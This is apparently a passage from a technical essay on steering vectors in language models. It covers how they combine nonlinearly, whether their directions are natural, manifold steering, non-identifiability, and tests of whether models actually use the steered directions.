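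A defender of linearity could reply that the trained vectors are mixtures. Suppose three tokens all start with a logit of 0. One vector adds 3, 0 and 2 to their logits, so the first token wins. Another adds 0, 3 and 2, so the second wins. Together they add 3, 3 and 4, so the third token wins, even though the effects simply add. Even two fixed logit biases can do this. A single bias can also favour different tokens at different strengths, because a token with a low starting logit and a large bias overtakes the others only at high strength.

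This reply works less well for tasks than for tokens. Only one token can fill each position, but a text can be gloomy and have some other property at the same time. If v were a mixture, the higher strengths should often produce several of the tasks together, whereas Hewitt reports one task at each strength. The mixture account also predicts that v_1 and v_2 each make the third task slightly more likely on their own, which would be worth checking.

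### Are some directions more natural than others?

Hewitt answers the objection that his vectors are artificial by arguing that averages of activations are no more natural and that trained vectors steer better. He adds that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and finds some merit in an argument by Africa (2026) that differences of means ought to work.

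His point about performance doesn't settle the matter, because a direction can evidently steer a model well even if the model's own activations don't vary with the concept along it. On the AxBench concepts, difference of means was excellent at detection but poor at steering, while the fine-tuned directions that Hsu and colleagues tested were good at steering but poor at detection.

That suggests one possible definition, in which a steering vector is natural if ordinary text moves activations along it about as far as the steering does. Ordinary text moves activations along a difference of means almost by construction, but steering can easily move them farther, as it did when the Golden Gate Bridge entry was set to ten times its highest observed value. Calling Hewitt's vectors unnatural in this sense would require measuring how far ordinary text moves activations along them.

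Hewitt's vectors are not the only ones that have caused trouble when added together. He cites van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), who both had difficulty steering for several concepts at once. The risk-taking vectors combined well, but the researchers had picked them for a strong effect on one output and little effect on the other.

### Linear in some directions and over some ranges

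Hewitt accepts the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models use some directions linearly in some contexts. He rejects relying on linearity in interpretability and safety work without testing it.

Most steering works without perfect linearity. Ostermann and colleagues argue that it needs only places in the model where adding a vector has a predictable effect. For example, the persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues had a linear effect on the log-odds only over a limited range of strengths. Within that range, someone can predict the effect of halving the strength. Outside it, or when adding a second vector, they have to run the model to find out the effect.

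Some concepts need to be steered along a curved path. If the days of the week lie on a circle, steering in a straight line from Monday towards Thursday passes through the middle, where activations represent no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering along the shape of the representation moves the output smoothly from the starting distribution to the target. The paper suggests that straight-line steering may produce incoherent text because it matches the target only on average.

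### Does the model use the direction itself?

Successful steering proves that the later layers respond to a vector, but not that the model uses that direction for the concept when nobody is steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can't identify a unique vector, because many different vectors at the same layer have indistinguishable effects. If a direction n has no effect on the later layers, then v and v + n steer identically. If n is also perpendicular to v and three times as long, the cosine between v and v + n is only 0.32. On several models and traits, they found that perpendicular changes to a vector made almost no difference to its effect. Braun's results for seven prompt types also support this, since vectors with a cosine as low as 0.07 worked about equally well.

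In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are meant to steer towards. For 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, he broke each vector down into sparse autoencoder features and checked whether the concept's feature was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The fault may lie with the autoencoder as much as with the vectors, because autoencoders miss some of a model's features and their labels can be wrong.

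Better controls can at least rule out simpler explanations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires that the target's direction make a target word more likely relative to a control word, that the control's direction do the reverse, and that random directions do neither. Steering met these requirements at every size of Qwen3 model tested. The results did not support an apparent law that larger models respond more strongly, because the same raw steering strength is a different intervention in each model.

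Passing a behavioural test shows only what happens when a direction v is added. A more informative experiment runs the model on text that already evokes the concept, removes the activation's component along v, and checks whether the concept still affects the model's output. If it doesn't, the model was using v or a direction that overlaps with it. If it does, the model may represent the concept in another form or recompute it at a later layer, as may have happened when Henry removed negation from GPT-2 XL.
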